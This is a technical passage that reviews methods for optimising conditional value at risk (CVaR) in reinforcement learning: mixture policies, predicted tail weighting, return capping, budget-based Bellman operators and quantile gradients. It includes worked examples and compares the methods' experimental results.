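The 2024 mixture policy of Luo and colleagues needs no control over the environment. In state s, the agent follows an adjustable policy with probability w(s) and a risk-neutral policy otherwise. The CVaR gradient trains w and the adjustable policy. The risk-neutral policy learns from all stored episodes through offline reinforcement learning, without new interaction.

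The risk-neutral part leads the agent to the goal more often, which raises the lowest returns and breaks up a flat tail. In a small maze with one hazardous square, w was high only around the starting point, where the safe and risky routes separate. Beyond that point, the risk-neutral actions were also right for CVaR.

The mixture assumes that caution matters in only some states. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a lunar lander task where the riskier side also gave a higher average return, and it converged to the risk-neutral policy. The mixture also adds no tail observations. It uses the otherwise discarded episodes to improve the policy's general competence, but the part that learns caution still depends on the worst fraction α of episodes.

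### Predicting which episodes will end in the tail

If two episodes are identical up to some step and then, by chance, only one ends in the tail, the standard estimator penalises the early decisions in that episode and ignores the same decisions in the other. Kim and Min (2024) instead weight each reward by the predicted probability, at that moment, that the episode will end in the tail (*Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*). If half of the episodes that enter an icy stretch end in the tail, the reward received on entering gets a weight of 0.5 in all of them.

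Let Qₜ be this probability given everything up to and including reward rₜ. Converted from costs to returns, and for a distribution without a jump at the cutoff, their formula is

α × CVaR(α) = average of the sum of Qₜ × rₜ.

It holds because the average stays the same when we replace the final outcome, tail or not, with the conditional probability of ending in the tail. The replacement also removes some of the noise from later events. Every episode contributes, though usually with a small weight, and a standard policy gradient algorithm can process the weighted rewards. Because Qₜ depends on the policy, the update includes correction terms with multipliers that the user must fix or tune.

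The formula can fail badly if some returns equal the cutoff. In the running example at α = 5%, the cutoff is 10, so every return is at or below it and every weight is 1. The weighted sum is then the mean return, 8.9, instead of α × CVaR, which is −0.6. An agent that maximised this sum would ignore the risk.

Even without jumps, the method has to learn both a predictor and a cutoff from scarce data. The predictor learns from labels that mark only a fraction α of episodes as bad. The method learns the cutoff from complete returns, using the slow quantile learning rule. In the running example, that rule took about 20,000 episodes to reach the catastrophe at the 0.5% level. Until both are accurate, the agent weights its rewards by the wrong probabilities.

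*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) applies the idea to a method that learns action values. The method learns the probability of ending in the tail separately from the expected return there, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and is easier to learn from a few highly variable returns. It also varies the cutoff randomly between episodes, so the agent tries both bolder and more cautious behaviour. Kim and Min report better CVaR and more stable learning, but the theory again assumes returns without jumps.

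### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return at a constant C. They proved that if C equals the α-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's returns, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR. For any policy, the worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times its CVaR to that average, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α)C. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits and has the highest possible CVaR, so any policy with the same average capped return must have the same CVaR.

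Good episodes all have the same return after capping, but they still affect the gradient because the algorithm subtracts a baseline from every return to reduce noise. If the baseline is the average capped return, say 3, and the cap is 10, each episode that reaches the cap gets a weight of +7, which makes its actions more likely. The standard estimator uses the cap as the baseline, so these episodes get a weight of zero. For a fixed cap, the two versions have the same expected gradient, apart from the factor 1/α.

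How much noise this removes depends on how many episodes fall below the cap. The two examples here assume that g is about equally large in good and bad episodes. Early in training, 90% of episodes might fall below the cap by the same amount, and using the mean as the baseline then reduces the variance tenfold. In the running example with a cap of 10, only 1% of episodes fall below it, and the variance drops by 1%. Capping therefore helps an agent learn to succeed but does almost nothing to help measure a rare catastrophe.

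Mead and colleagues also divide the capped return among the steps, crediting each step with the change in the capped running total. If the cap is 10 and the running total is 8, a reward of 5 raises the total to 13 and gets a credit of 2. A loss of 6 then lowers the total to 7 and gets a credit of −3. These credits let them use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy and learns a baseline for each state.

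The correct cap depends on the unknown optimal policy. In practice, the cap moves gradually towards the α-quantile of the latest batch, so it has the same sampling error as the cutoff. If the tail is flat, the cap could also settle at the flat value, which would make all capped returns equal. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, such as a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

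The safe and risky options from before show how sensitive the choice can be. The table gives the average capped return of each.

| Cap | Safe option | Risky option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Safe |
| 5 (correct) | 5 | 3.95 | Safe |
| 7 | 5 | 5.93 | Risky |
| 10 | 5 | 8.9 | Risky |

If an agent currently takes the risky option, the 5% quantile of its returns is 10. If it sets the cap at 10, the risky option looks better and the agent keeps taking it. A cap that is too low leads to the safe option in this example, but it gives the same score to all policies whose returns always exceed it.

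Similarly, in the Guarded Mazes, the final policy depended strongly on the minimum cap. The theoretically correct value worked worst because the agent settled on the short path before discovering the long one. On the lunar lander, only the CVaR of the best risk-neutral policy worked reliably as the minimum cap, and finding that policy took 400,000 extra steps.

With a suitable minimum, return capping learned the CVaR-optimal path in all six runs of the continuous maze at α = 5%. PPO restricted to the worst 5% of episodes learned that path in two of six runs, learned the short path in one and never reached the goal in the other three. No run with the standard CVaR gradient reached the goal. On a road-navigation task, the restricted PPO performed about as well as return capping, but only after Mead and colleagues excluded its two failed runs, out of eight, from the main plot.

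### Solving for every cutoff at once

The policy with the best CVaR may depend on the rewards collected so far, because an agent close to the cutoff has more reason for caution than one far above it. A 2011 method by Bäuerle and Ott therefore adds a budget to the state, which is the amount the agent can still lose before its return falls below the cutoff. The agent receives no reward until the end, when it receives minus its final shortfall, so it is hard to work out which step caused the shortfall. An endless task with discounting has no final step, and a value of zero everywhere satisfies the recursion, so an algorithm that starts with all values at zero never learns anything.

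In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) count the shortfall in the reward as it arises. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the rewards are −4, −8 and −3.

| Reward | Budget after the step | Credit, Bäuerle and Ott | Credit, Muni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −3 | −5 | −5 | −3 |

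Without discounting, these credits equal the ones return capping gives when the cap is set at the cutoff. The theoretical advantage is that the update now shrinks errors by the factor γ from any bounded starting values. Unlike with capping, Muni and colleagues don't have to guess the cutoff in advance, because they learn action values for a grid of budgets and then search for the best starting budget.

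The search can escape the local optimum that traps a policy gradient. For the safe and risky options at α = 5%, the highest achievable values of u − (mean shortfall)/α at cutoffs u = 0, 5, 7 and 10 are 0, 5, −14.4 and −12. The maximum is at u = 5, where the safe option is best.

One recorded transition also updates every budget, because the next budget can be calculated from the reward. An episode outside the tail at one cutoff is inside it at a higher one, so the method discards nothing. However, the 5,000 updates from one transition all use the same observed outcome. If no catastrophe occurs in the trials of the risky option, the search assigns that option a CVaR of 10 and selects it.

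The search also divides errors in the learned values by α. For a budget grid with spacing Δ, the error in CVaR is guaranteed to be at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), which is 9,900Δ when γ = 0.99 and α = 1%.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a robot had to avoid craters. At low α, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters. The version that learned from samples closely matched the one given the transition probabilities, except where the preferred route changed. They did not test neural networks, which would have to generalise across budgets as well as states.

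### Adding the gradients of quantiles

CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) therefore train on a weighted sum of CVaR, with its usual gradient, and the average of those quantiles, whose gradient they approximate by dynamic programming from a quantile critic.

Each episode starts with a quantile level drawn at random between 0 and α. Suppose the level is 5% and the critic's quantile at that level is −20. After a reward of −1, the rest of the episode must return −19 to total −20, ignoring discounting. The agent finds the level at which the critic's quantile in the next state reaches −19 and continues with that level.

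At each step, the action's weight is the bracketed term from the QTD update, the current level minus the share of targets below the current quantile. At the 5% level, an action gets +0.05 if no target falls below the quantile and −0.95 if all do. Successful steps therefore contribute to the update, and a flat tail in the batch doesn't cancel the signal. But the weight doesn't depend on how far the targets fall below the quantile, so the severity of a catastrophe can affect this part of the update only through the critic's estimates.

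This brings back the problems of learned tail quantiles. The critic bootstraps, has fixed levels and trains on the agent's own episodes. If it has missed a catastrophe, it supplies the wrong levels and the wrong comparisons. It keeps its outputs in order by predicting the lowest quantile and adding positive gaps. In tests by Shen and colleagues, this design was less accurate in the tail than an unconstrained network. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge from arbitrary starting values. They suggest gradually reducing the quantile term's weight to zero, which restores the convergence properties of the standard CVaR gradient but also its reliance on the worst episodes.

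Their experiments, the most recent comparison of these methods, ran each method ten times per task, with 20 episodes per update. In each task, one region added normally distributed noise to the reward, and the cautious policy avoided that region.

| Method | Maze, α = 10% | Lunar lander, α = 20% | Balancing a pole, α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Failed | Slow to reach high returns | Cautious but slow to learn |
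| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard |
| Predicted tail membership | Early progress, then failed | Failed | High returns, often in the noisy region |
| Return capping | High returns, cautious in only some runs | High returns, less cautious | High returns, often in the noisy region |
| Added quantile gradients | Cautious in all runs | Best CVaR, most cautious | High returns and cautious |

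The quantile term clearly helped, but the small batches put the standard gradient at a severe disadvantage. In a batch of 20, the cutoff at α = 10% is the second-lowest return, so at most one episode has a non-zero weight. At α = 20%, at most three do. The maze results may also understate how well return capping can perform. Luo and Delage say the optimal policy's true quantile was available to set the cap, and Mead and colleagues had found that value to be the worst minimum cap in their own mazes.

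None of these tasks contains a rare catastrophe. The noisy regions give a new random reward on every visit, with a standard deviation of 30 in the maze, so a few dozen visits are enough to reveal the danger. If a hazard occurred once in 1,000 visits, most batches of 20 episodes would contain no example of it, and reweighting the episodes would not add one. Of the methods described here, only CeSoR makes such events more frequent, and Luo and Delage excluded it from the comparison because it requires control over the environment's randomness.
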